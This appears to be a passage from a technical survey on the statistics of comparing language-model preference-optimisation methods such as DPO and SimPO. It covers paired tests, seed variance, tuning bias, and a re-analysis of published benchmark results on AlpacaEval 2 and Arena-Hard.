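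If results within a group of $m$ prompts have a correlation of $r$, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+r(m-1)}$. This factor is only 1.10 for pairs of prompts with a correlation of 0.2, but 3.5 for 23 pooled translations of each prompt with a correlation of 0.5. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, cites Miller (2024) for the finding that standard errors can more than triple once the analysis allows for repeated sampling of the same item.

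When prompts have repeated answers or judge runs, the bootstrap should likewise redraw prompts and keep all the runs of each prompt together. Four judge runs on each of 500 prompts reduce the judge's noise, but the sample size is still 500, not 2,000. Indeed's *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses simulated data to test whether several bootstrap methods give intervals of the right width. It varies the number of inputs and the number of runs per input, and checks how often each method's 95% interval contains the true value, using 2,000 trials for each set-up and 5,000 redraws per trial.

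### Comparing two methods prompt by prompt

To put an interval around the gap between two win rates, the researcher needs to know how the two checkpoints did on the same prompts, which the separate intervals around each win rate don't show. Here are the invented results again, simplified to one win or loss per prompt.

| | DPO wins | DPO loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method wins | 125 | 90 | 215 |
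| New method loses | 66 | 219 | 285 |
| Total | 191 | 309 | 500 |

Let $a_i$ be 1 if the new method beats the baseline on prompt $i$ and 0 if it loses, let $b_i$ be the same for DPO, and let $d_i = a_i - b_i$. The average of $d_i$ is the gap, and its uncertainty depends on

$$\text{Var}(d) = \text{Var}(a) + \text{Var}(b) - 2\,\text{Cov}(a,b).$$

The covariance term is the shared uncertainty that cancels when both checkpoints tend to win on the same prompts. The paired standard error follows directly from the differences, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets out, following Miller:

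$$\text{SE}(\bar d) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

In the example, $d_i$ is +1 on 90 prompts, −1 on 66 and 0 on the other 344. The gap is $24/500$, or 4.8 points. The variance of $d_i$ is $156/500 - 0.048^2 \approx 0.310$, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95% interval of ±4.9. If the researcher ignored the pairing and combined the two separate standard errors, the interval would be ±6.1.

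The sign test uses only the 156 informative prompts. If the methods were equally good, these would split like tosses of a fair coin, with 78 expected on each side and a standard deviation of 6.2. A result of 90 is 1.92 standard deviations above 78, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.055 (about 0.065 by the exact calculation). The interval, −0.1 to +9.7 points, is more useful than the verdict "not significant" because it shows that the data are consistent with anything from no improvement to one about twice the observed gap.

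The same gap can be stronger evidence when the checkpoints behave more alike. If only 100 prompts were informative and split 62 to 38, the gap would still be 4.8 points, but the interval would shrink to ±3.9 and the p-value to 0.016. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two win rates.

Arena-Hard's five verdicts and triple weights require a small change. The researcher draws 500 prompts with replacement and, for each draw, takes all the verdicts on both checkpoints. The program computes the two weighted win rates from this sample and subtracts one from the other. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Drawing whole prompts keeps the verdicts from both answer orders together and keeps the checkpoints paired. Each strong verdict still has triple weight in the score but counts only once as evidence. The procedure also works for length-controlled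 win rates if the program refits the regression for both checkpoints in each round.

A paired comparison needs per-prompt verdicts, which benchmarks save but papers rarely report. Per-prompt results for 72 models on LMArena's benchmark are public, so anyone can practise a paired comparison without paying for a judge.

Comparing a model with itself is a useful check on the whole procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes this test, using two samples from one model, so the true difference is zero. For a DPO study, the researcher can generate a second set of answers from one checkpoint with a little randomness and score both sets. If the difference between their scores repeatedly falls outside the calculated interval, the interval is too narrow.

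### Training each method more than once

A paired test on two checkpoints can show that one checkpoint is better. To show that one method is better, the researcher also has to know how much a method's score varies between training runs.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) introduces GAPO, which gives less weight to preference pairs whose ranking weakens when the model's weights change slightly. It compares GAPO with SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, using Mistral-7B-Instruct models trained with three new seeds per method and fixed settings. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

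| Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average | Standard deviation | Development seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 30.4% | 30.9% | 33.0% | 31.4% | 1.4 | 32.1% |
| GAPO | 33.9% | 34.3% | 35.3% | 34.5% | 0.7 | 35.7% |

SimPO's score varies by 2.6 points when only the seed changes, more than the lead many papers report for a new method. GAPO still scores higher, since its worst run beats SimPO's best. Its lead is 3.1 points, with a 95% interval of about ±2.8 from a t-test that treats the six runs as independent. With only three runs per method, a test that uses ranks alone gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10 even though every GAPO run beats every SimPO run. The paper also notes that GAPO varies less between runs, but three runs are far too few to show this.

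GAPO scored higher with the seed used during its development than with any of the three new seeds. The gap from the average is only 1.2 points and could be chance, but it could also be because some design decisions happened to suit that seed, so reporting it separately was the right choice.

Seed effects differ between methods and tasks, so a researcher can't assume that the spread across seeds reported in one paper applies to another experiment. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds, against gains of 3.9 to 4.6 points over ordinary DPO. In *CaveBench* (2026), where a model has to reconstruct a sequence of events exactly, two SimPO runs both scored 57.2% overall, while two runs of KTO, another preference-optimisation method, scored 47.8% and 50.3%. On sequences of four events, the SimPO runs scored 57.0%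 and 55.0%, and the KTO runs were 6.5 points apart. The KTO runs had identical scores on sequences of six.

Variation from prompts and from training can go into one rough formula:

$$\text{SE}(\text{gap}) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2}{n} + \frac{s_A^2+s_B^2}{k}},$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences, $n$ is the number of prompts, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations between training runs, and $k$ is the number of runs per method. It is slightly too cautious, because noise in answers and verdicts enters both terms. Take the paired example above and suppose that its two methods varied between runs as much as SimPO and GAPO did. With one run each, the interval for the gap widens from ±4.9 to ±5.7 points. Three runs each bring it back to ±5.2, and a single run each on 1,000 prompts would give ±4.6. Extra runs are still necessary, since without them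 nobody knows $s_A$ and $s_B$, but they cannot make up for too few prompts.

### Choosing the best of many results

Researchers usually try several settings for each method and report the one with the best score. If they use the benchmark itself to choose the setting, the reported score is too high on average, because the highest-scoring setting tends to be lucky as well as good.

The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. When 16 settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, the top-scoring setting therefore looks, on average, about 2.6 points better than it is.

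| Settings tried | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 4 | 1.5 points |
| 8 | 2.1 points |
| 16 | 2.6 points |
| 32 | 3.1 points |

These figures are too high for most real searches, because all the settings are tested on the same prompts. An easy set of prompts raises every score without favouring any setting, so the errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the excess for 16 settings falls to 1.9 points. The excess also falls when some settings are clearly worse than others, because fewer of them are then likely to get the top score.

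Picking the best-scoring setting distorts a comparison most when one method is tuned more than the other. If a researcher tries 16 settings for the new method and takes DPO's from an earlier paper, the full excess in the new method's score counts as an advantage over DPO. If the researcher also tries four settings for DPO, the unfair advantage is still 1.1 points. Trying the same number for both makes the excess roughly cancel on average, but both scores remain inflated and can't be fairly compared with a score from a single run.

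Choosing which benchmark results to report has the same effect. A method exactly as good as DPO will beat it on at least one of four independent measures 94% of the time, so with raw and length-controlled win rates on several benchmarks to choose from, at least one will nearly always show a lead.

The remedy is to choose settings on one set of prompts and report the score on another. Arena-Hard v0.1 is easy to split this way because its prompts come in pairs from the same topic, so one prompt from each pair can be used for tuning and the other for the final test. However, halving the test set widens the score's confidence interval by about 40%. Tuning on other prompts with the same judge avoids this, because the whole benchmark is kept for the final test.

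### Published comparisons under these rules

Chen and colleagues' paper, which compares AdaDPO with DPO, is more careful than most. AdaDPO modifies DPO to raise the preferred answer's probability as strongly as it lowers the rejected answer's. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both methods at the same 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ and scored every checkpoint. They reported each method's best result, which they call standard practice in this literature.

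| Measure | DPO | AdaDPO | Published uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 42.9% | 41.5% | 41.1–44.6% and 39.7–43.1% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 46.4% | 48.3% | – |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 44.5% | 46.1% | standard error of 1.8 points each |
| MT-Bench | 8.01 | 8.03 | – |

On Arena-Hard, where DPO leads by 1.4 points, they conclude from the overlapping intervals that the difference is not statistically significant. Overlap alone would not prove this, but the conclusion is right, because the two intervals imply a standard error of 1.2 points for the difference and a p-value of about 0.26. This does not show that the methods are equal, since even at face value the intervals are consistent with DPO being nearly 4 points better or 1 point worse. To show that two methods are practically equal, a researcher has to choose in advance a range of differences too small to matter,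 then obtain an interval for the difference that lies entirely within it.

The same caution applies to AlpacaEval 2, where AdaDPO leads. Its lead of 1.6 points in raw win rate is smaller than the standard error of a single score. The results across all 16 settings in the search are better evidence, because they don't depend on one lucky checkpoint. AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate at 13 settings and the higher raw win rate at 9. If the 16 comparisons were independent, the p-values would be about 0.02 and 0.80. But all the checkpoints answered the same 805 prompts, so a set of prompts that happened to suit AdaDPO would favour it at many settings. The search therefore provides moderate evidence that AdaDPO improves the length-controlled win rate, and no evidence that it improves the raw win rate.

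*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* presents a much smaller lead as an improvement. Its new method has a raw win rate of 25.15% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 24.60% for DPO. The gap of 0.55 points equals about 4.5 of the 805 prompts. The paper gives no interval for AlpacaEval 2, but *ConfPO* (2025) lists a standard error of 1.5 points for a model with a raw win rate of 25.0%. If both models had that standard error and their results were not paired by prompt, the standard error of the gap would be 2.1 points, nearly four times the gap. Pairing would reduce it, but the gap would be significant only if the two models' verdicts had a correlation of about 0.98 across prompts.

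Tuning could also explain a lead of this size. The main experiments set the method's parameter $\gamma$ to 0.25. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 as the judge, five values of $\gamma$ from 0.20 to 0.40 gave raw win rates between 26.1% and 28.4%. The highest win rate came from 0.25 and was 1.3 points above the average of the five. If the researchers chose 0.25 for its AlpacaEval 2 score, that choice alone could have raised the score by more than the method's lead over DPO.

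The method's 3.7-point lead over DPO on Arena-Hard, 32.6% to 28.9%, is more promising. The paper gives 90% intervals, which are about a sixth narrower than 95% intervals from the same data, so they need to be converted before being compared with Chen and colleagues' intervals. Taken at face value, they imply a p-value of about 0.02 for the gap, but this rises to 0.17 if the standard errors are 40% too small. A paired analysis of the verdicts could show which p-value is closer to correct, at least for these two checkpoints.

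The word "significantly" can mislead too. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the 10% of prompts where a reward model's preferences between sampled answers varied most. They call its raw win rate of 37.0% on AlpacaEval 2 significantly higher than 36.5%, the best result from training on all the data. The difference amounts to four prompts, and they give no confidence interval for it. Still, merely matching the full dataset's result with a tenth of the data would be valuable. Even without a paired comparison, the scores make it unlikely that using the smaller dataset lowers the win rate by more than about 3.5 points. A related experiment has the advantage of being repeated across two models and two datasets. In every case, training on the half of the dataset with the most varied preferences beat training on a random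 half, by 0.2 to 3.4 points in length-controlled win rate.

Some reporting errors are visible without any calculation. In its detailed results, *ConfPO* lists an Arena-Hard win rate of 8.0% for R-DPO, with a 95% interval from 8.4% to 11.1%. An interval should contain its score, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong.

Papers also disagree about which benchmark is noisier. *SGDPO* (2025) repeated judge calls on identical answers and found MT-Bench relatively consistent and AlpacaEval 2 more variable. Wang and colleagues saw MT-Bench's judge give the same model different marks on one question, and they trust AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard more. Both can be right, because MT-Bench reports an average mark out of ten while the other two report percentages. The noise matters relative to the gap between methods, which is often tiny on MT-Bench. Chen and colleagues draw no conclusion from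 their own MT-Bench gap of 0.02.

### What to report

Some papers already publish much of what a reader needs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of DPO with fresh answers generated during training, releases its judge instructions and settings and reports the seeds with the mean and variance of the results. The author checklist printed in *Beyond Pairs* (2026) asks which sources of variation the error bars cover, how the authors calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. For a comparison of two preference-optimisation methods, a full report would include:

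- the versions of the benchmark, judge and baseline model, the judge's instructions, and the settings for generating answers;
- the gap between the methods with a 95% interval from a paired analysis, and what the bootstrap redrew;
- the number of informative prompts and how they split;
- the score of every training run, with its seed;
- the number of settings tried for each method, and the prompts used to choose among them;
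- the results on every benchmark and measure, including those without a gain;
- the answers and verdicts for each prompt, so that others can repeat the analysis.

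## What published comparisons of methods show

Many papers on preference optimisation reuse the experimental setup from the SimPO paper. Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other methods on four starting models, released the trained checkpoints, and encouraged other researchers to use the same settings. Later studies have repeated parts of the experiment with more tuning or a different judge, and their results show how much of the original ranking is due to the loss functions.

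### The SimPO experiment

DPO rewards an answer for becoming more probable than it was under the reference model. But the trained model generates answers without the reference model, and the answer with the higher reward can have the lower average log-probability per token. Meng and colleagues found that this happened in almost half of the UltraFeedback pairs in which a DPO-trained model correctly gave the preferred answer the higher reward.

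SimPO removes this mismatch by using the average log-probability per token as the reward. It also asks the preferred answer to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, a(y_w) - \beta\, a(y_l) - \gamma\big)\big], \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}.$$

Here $a(y)$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $y$. Suppose a preferred answer of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −80, and a rejected answer of 200 tokens has one of −240. The averages are −0.8 and −1.2. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the expression in the brackets is $2 \times 0.4 - 1 = -0.2$, and the loss is 0.80. The model already ranks this pair correctly, but the loss stays high because the lead is smaller than the margin. (SimPO's $\beta$ only scales the reward. It doesn't hold the model to a reference, so its usual values of 2 to 2.5 are not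 comparable with DPO's.)

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each in a base and an Instruct version. They first tuned the base models on UltraChat, a set of about 200,000 conversations, and then applied each preference method using UltraFeedback. Developers had already tuned the Instruct models extensively, so these models wrote five new answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. The reward model PairRM scored the answers, and the best and worst became the preference pair.

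The table gives each method's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then its win rate on Arena-Hard v0.1, both in per cent. The last column gives MT-Bench scores for the Llama-3-8B base model, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO all combine a comparison of two answers with supervised training on the preferred one. KTO can learn from unpaired answers.

| Method | Mistral base | Mistral Instruct | Llama-3 base | Llama-3 Instruct | MT-Bench, Llama-3 base |
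|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 8.4 / 1.3 | 17.1 / 12.6 | 6.2 / 3.3 | 26.0 / 22.3 | 5.2 |
| RRHF | 11.6 / 5.8 | 25.3 / 18.1 | 12.1 / 6.3 | 31.3 / 26.5 | 5.8 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 / 7.3 | 24.1 / 18.9 | 12.3 / 6.0 | 26.9 / 26.2 | 6.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 40.3 / 32.6 | 6.5 |
| IPO | 11.8 / 7.5 | 20.3 / 16.2 | 14.4 / 17.8 | 35.6 / 30.5 | 6.5 |
| CPO | 9.8 / 6.9 | 23.8 / 22.6 | 10.8 / 5.8 | 28.9 / 28.8 | 6.0 |
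| KTO | 13.1 / 5.6 | 24.5 / 17.9 | 14.2 / 12.5 | 33.1 / 26.4 | 6.3 |
| ORPO | 14.7 / 7.0 | 24.5 / 20.8 | 12.2 / 10.8 | 28.5 / 25.8 | 6.1 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 / 8.0 | 27.3 / 16.1 | 17.6 / 17.2 | 41.1 / 33.1 | 6.6 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 | 22.0 / 23.4 | 44.7 / 33.8 | 6.6 |

Starting from the Llama-3 base model, the nine methods' Arena-Hard scores range from 5.8% to 23.4%, while their MT-Bench scores range only from 5.8 to 6.6. SimPO and R-DPO have the same MT-Bench score but differ by 6.2 percentage points on Arena-Hard. Starting from the Instruct model, the top three methods are close even on Arena-Hard, with SimPO at 33.8%, R-DPO at 33.1% and DPO at 32.6%.

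The starting model matters at least as much as the method. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard before training with any of the compared methods, almost as high as the base model scored after training with the best of them.

SimPO leads DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points in length-controlled win rate. Meng and colleagues tuned every method, but their search ranges allow 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and only 12 for DPO. Picking the best of 48 noisy scores instead of the best of 12 adds less than one point on average, so luck in the search can't explain these leads. It could matter more if DPO's best settings were outside its search range. The smallest $\beta$ in that range was 0.01, and later studies suggest this was too high.

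### Which of these differences exceed the noise

The nine trained checkpoints from each starting model form 36 pairs. Meng and colleagues list a 95% interval for each Arena-Hard score. Counting the pairs whose intervals do not overlap gives Arena-Hard's separability for checkpoints that share a starting model. The last column shows SimPO's lead over DPO divided by the standard error that the two intervals imply.

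| Starting model | Pairs separated | SimPO's lead over DPO | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 18 of 36 | 6.2 points | 6.6 |
| Mistral Instruct | 12 of 36 | 4.7 points | 3.8 |
| Llama-3 base | 26 of 36 | 7.5 points | 5.3 |
| Llama-3 Instruct | 15 of 36 | 1.2 points | 0.8 |

Arena-Hard separates 71 of the 144 pairs, or 49%, compared with 87.4% of the pairs among LMSYS's twenty unrelated models. The figure is this high partly because some methods did very badly. Arena-Hard separates none of the six pairs among the four best methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (SimPO, R-DPO, DPO and IPO).

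Arena-Hard's usual bootstrap also makes standard errors too small, perhaps by half. If so, the correct numbers in the last column would be about half as large. SimPO's lead over DPO would still be clear for both base models, but borderline for Mistral Instruct and absent for Llama-3 Instruct. These tests compare only the specific checkpoints, since the paper gives a single score for each method and starting model.

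Meng and colleagues remark that many variants of DPO show no advantage over it, and their table supports this. Excluding SimPO, the table compares seven methods with DPO on four starting models, for a total of 28 comparisons. On length-controlled win rate, DPO scores lower in only three, all against R-DPO. On Arena-Hard, it scores lower in eight, five of them on Mistral Instruct. This may be the most trustworthy result in the paper, because the researchers had an interest in SimPO's score but not in whether IPO or KTO beat DPO.

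### What SimPO's lead depends on

Unlike DPO, SimPO averages over tokens, adds a margin and uses no reference model. Meng and colleagues tested the averaging separately by adding it to DPO while keeping the reference model.

| Loss | Mistral base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 |
| DPO, averaged over tokens | 21.0 / 15.2 | 21.7 / 15.6 |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8 / 11.7 | 30.9 / 20.5 |
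| SimPO without averaging | 11.9 / 9.4 | 19.1 / 16.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 |

On the Mistral base model, averaging alone gives DPO nearly all of SimPO's advantage. On Mistral Instruct, the same change lowers DPO's length-controlled win rate by five points. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The UltraFeedback pairs used for the base model have a strong length bias, whereas the preferred and rejected answers that Mistral Instruct wrote are of similar length. A change to the loss can therefore look like a general improvement when it mainly corrects a fault in one dataset.

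The quality of the preference labels mattered more than the choice between DPO and SimPO. A later experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct used a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, instead of PairRM to choose the best and worst answers.

| Method | Length-controlled, PairRM | Length-controlled, ArmoRM | Arena-Hard, PairRM | Arena-Hard, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 48.2% | 32.6% | 35.2% |
| IPO | 35.6% | 46.8% | 30.5% | 36.6% |
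| R-DPO | 41.1% | 48.0% | 33.1% | 35.1% |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 53.7% | 33.8% | 36.5% |

Better labels raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7.9 points, almost twice SimPO's original lead over it. On Arena-Hard, IPO moved from last of the four methods to first, although all four now score within 1.5 points of each other. Meng and colleagues conclude that a strong starting model and good data make the differences between methods less pronounced. This holds for Arena-Hard and for the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where DPO and SimPO both score 47.5%, but SimPO's length-controlled lead over DPO grew from 4.4 to 5.5 points. SimPO also used new settings in this comparison ($\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$), far outside the original search range.

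### Eight methods in one pipeline

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods more fairly in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, giving each the same starting point and a thorough hyperparameter search. They fine-tuned Llama models of three and eight billion parameters on UltraChat, then trained them on UltraFeedback, and tried at least six values of $\beta$ per method, usually with several learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

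ORPO and ASFT needed changes to fit the pipeline because they normally start from a base model and do supervised and preference training at once. In an experiment that used only UltraFeedback, the single-stage version of ORPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.8%. Running a separate supervised stage before training on ORPO's preference term alone raised this to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. Adding a coefficient $\beta$ to scale the preference term raised ORPO's score further in the main experiment.

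Gorbatovski and colleagues divide the eight losses into two groups. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. A pointwise loss has separate terms that push the preferred answer's reward up and the rejected answer's down. The table shows the best result for each method. Kimi K2.5 was the judge on MT-Bench.

| Method | Type of loss | 3B, length-controlled | 3B, Arena-Hard | 8B, length-controlled | 8B, Arena-Hard | 8B, MT-Bench |
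|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4% | 6.8% | 26.8% | 19.0% | 5.31 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2% | 6.8% | 28.2% | 19.1% | 5.22 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6% | 6.4% | 27.7% | 21.5% | 5.31 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7% | 6.6% | 28.3% | 20.9% | 5.52 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4% | 6.0% | 23.2% | 17.3% | 5.16 |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.3% | 5.1% | 23.2% | 15.1% | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6% | 4.8% | 23.2% | 15.2% | 5.14 |
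| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6% | 5.1% | 20.8% | 13.5% | 4.96 |

At eight billion parameters, every pairwise method beats every pointwise one on all three benchmarks. The average gap is 5.1 points in length-controlled win rate and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. There are 70 ways to assign four of the eight methods to the pairwise group, and only one puts the four best there, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. The p-value assumes the researchers fixed the grouping before they saw the scores.

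More tuning can't explain the pairwise methods' lead. By the published search ranges, SimPO had only seven combinations of settings and DPO 18, while the pointwise methods had 24 to 36. All four pairwise methods also stayed ahead when Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each method's three best settings, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky setting per method. ORPO had the highest single score, but its three best settings averaged 25.7%, the lowest of the four.

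The methods within the pairwise group are hard to tell apart. Their length-controlled win rates span 1.4 points, with standard errors of about 0.8 points each, and SimPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO on Arena-Hard is less than two standard errors. Raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differ more clearly between ORPO (28.6%) and DPO (23.7%). The gap is 2.7 standard errors even without pairing the prompts, but correcting for length removes most of it.

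On an easy task, even the difference between the groups did not show up. GPT-4o compared a three-billion-parameter model's summaries of Reddit posts with reference summaries. It preferred the model's summaries 90.2% to 92.6% of the time for seven of the eight methods. ASFT scored slightly lower, at 87.2%, and APO-Zero, a pointwise method, scored highest.

### Why pairwise losses may do better

Suppose a model gives the preferred answer a reward of 1 and the rejected answer a reward of −1. The pairwise loss $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$ is 0.13, and ASFT's pointwise loss, $-\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$, is 0.63. If both rewards increase by 2, the gap between them doesn't change, so the pairwise loss is still 0.13. The pointwise loss rises to 1.36 because the rejected answer now has a positive reward.

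Such shifts occur because some prompts get higher rewards than others for both of their answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues call this prompt-specific bias. They prove that a pairwise loss creates no direct pressure to change it, because the gradients on the two rewards cancel. A pointwise loss generally does, so a model uses part of its limited capacity to correct each prompt's overall reward level and has less left for ranking the answers.

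To test this explanation, they trained tiny neural networks on 2,000 artificial preference pairs and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random seeds. When the data had no prompt-specific bias, both kinds of loss were equally accurate. When they added a bias to about half of the prompts, the results depended on network size. With one hidden unit the methods' results overlapped, with three the pairwise losses were ahead, and with more than four all the methods did well. The language model results were similar. The methods were close on the smaller model, differed on the larger one, and were close again on the easy summarisation task.

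The proof describes the losses correctly, but the toy experiment only makes it plausible that this mechanism caused the five-point gap. In the trained language models, prompt-specific bias was higher after pairwise training at eight billion parameters, as the explanation predicts, but there was no clear pattern at three billion.

Results were similar on mathematics problems, which need no judge. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO averaged 31.5% to 32.8% over six tests with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, while the four pointwise methods averaged 30.8% to 31.0%. At seven billion parameters, the two groups' scores overlapped. One result from the larger model contradicts the claim that the definition of the reward is secondary. A reward based on a different measure of distance from the reference model averaged 28.4% with a pairwise loss, below all four standard pointwise methods.

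A supervised term in the loss made an even larger difference. Adding one to SimPO lowered its length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4% in Meng and colleagues' experiments with ArmoRM labels. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' study, ORPO trained after a separate supervised stage scored 13.4% with the supervised term in its loss and 24.1% without it. This may explain why RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO, which all include such a term, did poorly in the original SimPO comparison. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they averaged 28.9%, against 40.4% for the four pairwise methods without one. On Mistral Instruct, however, the four methods with the term had the higher average on Arena-Hard.

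### How far one setting can move DPO

Qu and colleagues measured how strongly DPO depends on $\beta$. They trained the Llama-3-8B base model on UltraFeedback with five values of $\beta$ and kept the other settings fixed. Their own method, LSC-DPO, starts from the same value and adjusts it during training. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting $\beta$ | DPO | LSC-DPO | LSC-DPO's lead |
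|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2% | 22.7% | 3.5 points |
| 0.05 | 10.4% | 19.6% | 9.2 points |
| 0.10 | 8.7% | 19.1% | 10.4 points |
| 0.30 | 8.3% | 15.3% | 7.0 points |
| 0.80 | 6.6% | 15.2% | 8.6 points |

At $\beta = 0.80$, DPO does no better than the SFT model, which scores 6.8%. DPO's best and worst settings differ by 12.6 points, almost as much as the range across ten existing methods in the same paper, from 6.4% for ORPO to 19.7% for SimPO.

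A large $\beta$ weakens training because the DPO loss flattens as $\beta$ times the preference gap grows. A pair's weight in the next update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta \times \text{gap})$, which is 0.5 when the gap is zero. Once the model has moved 5 units of log-probability in favour of the preferred answer, this factor is still 0.49 with $\beta = 0.01$, but only 0.02 with $\beta = 0.80$, so the model learns almost nothing more from the pair.

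The last column of the table shows how easily a weak baseline inflates a result. Qu and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ for their main comparison and reported a gain of 3.5 points. If they had run both methods at $\beta = 0.10$, a common choice, they could have reported a gain of 10.4 points.

Even 3.5 points may overstate the advantage, because 0.01 was the smallest $\beta$ they tried and DPO's score was still rising steeply as $\beta$ fell to that value. Gorbatovski and colleagues got DPO's best result on their eight-billion-parameter model with $\beta = 0.003$. They also found that the ratio of the learning rate to $\beta$ predicts a method's quality in much the same way at both model sizes, so a higher learning rate might recover part of what DPO loses at a larger $\beta$.

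LSC-DPO has a sensitive setting of its own, the target level that its controller is designed to maintain. Qu and colleagues narrowed the range of targets on separate data, but the targets in their main results are also the ones that scored highest on AlpacaEval 2, 0.40 for Llama and 0.35 for Qwen3-8B. With a target of 0.40, the Qwen model would have scored 18.9% instead of 22.1%, and its lead over DPO would have been 1.7 points instead of 4.9.

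### The same methods in three studies

All three papers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama base model on UltraChat and then on UltraFeedback. Gorbatovski and colleagues used Llama 3.1, and the other two papers used Llama 3. The table compares the papers' length-controlled win rates for the methods they share.

| Method | Meng and colleagues | Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qu and colleagues |
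|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| DPO | 18.2% | 26.8% | 19.2% |
| SimPO | 22.0% | 27.7% | 19.7% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 28.2% | 8.6% |
| ORPO | 12.2% | 28.3% | 6.4% |

ORPO comes last in two studies and first in the third. IPO's highest score is more than three times its lowest. Much of the difference probably comes from tuning, since Gorbatovski and colleagues searched wide ranges of settings for these methods, whereas Qu and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout. Removing ORPO's supervised term also improved its results.

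SimPO's lead over DPO is 3.8 points in the paper that introduced SimPO, 0.8 in the second study and 0.5 in the third. On Qwen3-8B, Qu and colleagues found DPO 0.4 points ahead. The first study may have undertuned DPO, and the two later studies may have undertuned SimPO. But each score has a standard error of about one point, so the two later studies provide no evidence that SimPO is better than DPO on this measure when training starts from a base model.

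### Old checkpoints, new judge

Qu and colleagues also planned to use Arena-Hard v0.1, but OpenAI had retired gpt-4-1106-preview, the version of GPT-4 Turbo used for the published scores. They rescored Meng and colleagues' released checkpoints for the Llama-3-8B base model with GPT-4.1 as the judge, on both v0.1 and the hard prompts of v2.0. The last column shows the average answer length on Arena-Hard in the original experiment. Two entries have alternative values because Meng and colleagues' main and detailed results disagree.

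| Checkpoint | Original score, v0.1 | GPT-4.1, v0.1 | GPT-4.1, v2.0 | Original length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 3.3% | 26.4% | 9.2% | 437 |
| CPO | 5.8% or 11.6% | 22.4% | 7.4% | 800 |
| SimPO | 23.4% | 20.1% | 1.8% | 704 |
| DPO | 15.9% | 16.3% | 2.3% | 563 |
| R-DPO | 17.2% | 14.5% | 1.4% | 527 |
| IPO | 17.8% | 13.4% | 1.4% | 608 |
| ORPO | 10.8% | 12.4% | 1.1% | 639 |
| KTO | 12.5% | 10.3% | 0.7% | 519 |
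| SLiC-HF | 6.0% or 10.3% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 676 |

In the rerun, every preference-trained checkpoint scores below the SFT model it started from. The original scores implied DPO would beat the SFT model in about 85% of direct comparisons, but the new scores imply about 35%. Taken literally, the new scores mean preference training on UltraFeedback made the model worse at demanding requests.

Qu and colleagues conclude that scores from the new set-up may not be comparable with the old ones, and leave Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation. The rerun does not include their own method, LSC-DPO, so it can't show whether LSC-DPO would also have fallen below the SFT model.

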